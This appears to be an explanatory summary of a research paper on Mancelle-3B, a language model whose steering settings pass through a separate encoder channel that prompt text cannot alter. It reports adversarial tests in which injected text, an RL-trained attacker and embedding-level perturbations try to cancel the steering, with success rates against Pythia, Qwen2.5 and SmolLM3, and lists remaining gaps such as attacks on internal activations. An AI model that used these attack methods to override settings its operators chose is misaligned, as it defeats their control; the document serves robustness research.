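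Castillo and colleagues mention three ways researchers have tried to separate instructions from other text: marking instructions and data in a structured format, giving them different internal representations, and adding a dedicated path to the system prompt inside a finished model. Their own approach builds the separation into the first stage of training.

### Mancelle's control channel

The model, Mancelle-3B, has two parts. A *decoder* writes text one token at a time, like an ordinary language model. An *encoder* reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. The decoder can use the encoder's output but sends nothing back to the encoder, so no text in the prompt can alter the encoder's representation of those features.

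The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles. Castillo and colleagues used one built for a Gemma 3 model, with about 65,000 features. They discarded the rare, overly common and uninterpretable features and grouped the rest into 844 units. They kept the vocabulary large because a developer who trains with a few hand-picked labels would have to train the model again to control anything else.

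Training goes as follows.

1. Divide each document into segments of roughly 256 tokens.
2. Run each segment through the autoencoder and note which units are active.
3. Give the encoder a selection of the active and inactive units.
4. Train the decoder to predict the segment from the earlier text and the encoder's output.
5. Train the model to predict which units will be active in the next segment.

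Step 4 gives the model advance information about the text it has to predict, so it learns to use the channel. To strengthen the effect, Castillo and colleagues splice together pieces of different documents. Suppose the earlier text makes it 95% certain that the next segment is about cooking rather than travel. A feature that identifies the topic then removes only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If splicing makes the two topics equally likely, the same feature removes a full bit, so ignoring the channel hurts the model's predictions more.

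Step 5 lets the model run without help by having it predict its own features for each new segment. A user steers it by blending those predictions with a chosen set of features. The set can come from example texts or from a one-sentence description that a small add-on translates into units.

### How well the channel holds

Castillo and colleagues steered models towards concepts from AxBench, and a language model scored how strongly each concept appeared, from 0 to 2. The main comparison was with Pythia 2.8B, an open model of similar size. They trained two versions of it on the same conversations they had used to teach Mancelle steering. One version got an instruction about the concept in its prompt, and the other got a SteerLM-style list of units with levels. They also prompted two stronger models, Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, without extra training.

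With no attack, Mancelle steered more strongly than the SteerLM-style version and less strongly than the version with instructions, which Castillo and colleagues say the comparison favours. Mancelle roughly matched the two prompted models on steering, but its answers were worse.

The researchers then added text to each request to try to cancel the steering while keeping the answer fluent. In one test, a language model proposed and refined the text, and in the other, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning.

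| Model and type of setting | Concept score kept (refined text) | Steered concepts lost (trained attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on SteerLM-style lists | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 26% | – |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompted | 19% | – |

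In the first column, Pythia trained on instructions kept nearly as much of its score as Mancelle did. This suggests that a separate channel isn't the only way to make the setting robust, and that training a model to follow a setting may account for much of the gap between Mancelle and the prompted models. The methods differ more clearly under the trained attacker.

Scores also fall when an attacker who can see inside the model adjusts part of its input numerically instead of writing words. In two versions of this test, Mancelle kept 81% to 92% of its score, while the two trained versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%. In the version with fewer restrictions, Mancelle still scored about 1.0 out of 2, and no other method scored above 0.60.

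Mancelle and Pythia also differ in their original training data, which could explain some of these results. The strongest evidence that the design itself helps comes from a smaller experiment, in which Castillo and colleagues trained a version of Mancelle with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data with the same procedure. After the attacks, the small Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with its best steering method.

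All of these attacks were attempts to remove a concept from an answer. They didn't test whether the model would refuse a harmful request, and resisting these attacks doesn't guarantee that it would. The channel also doesn't protect against a harmful setting. If the wrong person can write to the channel, the model will follow that person's choice more reliably than a prompted model would, so the limits on who may change the setting matter even more.

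The separation also has gaps. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal activity weakens steering in Mancelle about as much as in ordinary models. The model predicts features for itself based on the text so far, so text could in principle influence the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals, but they present it as an open vulnerability.

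Mancelle is also a weak model. It answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% for Pythia and 57% for Qwen2.5. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap with Pythia to training on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. They repeated the data partly because labelling enough text to use each document only once would take about half as much computation as the training itself. Nobody knows yet whether the robustness would carry over to a much larger model.
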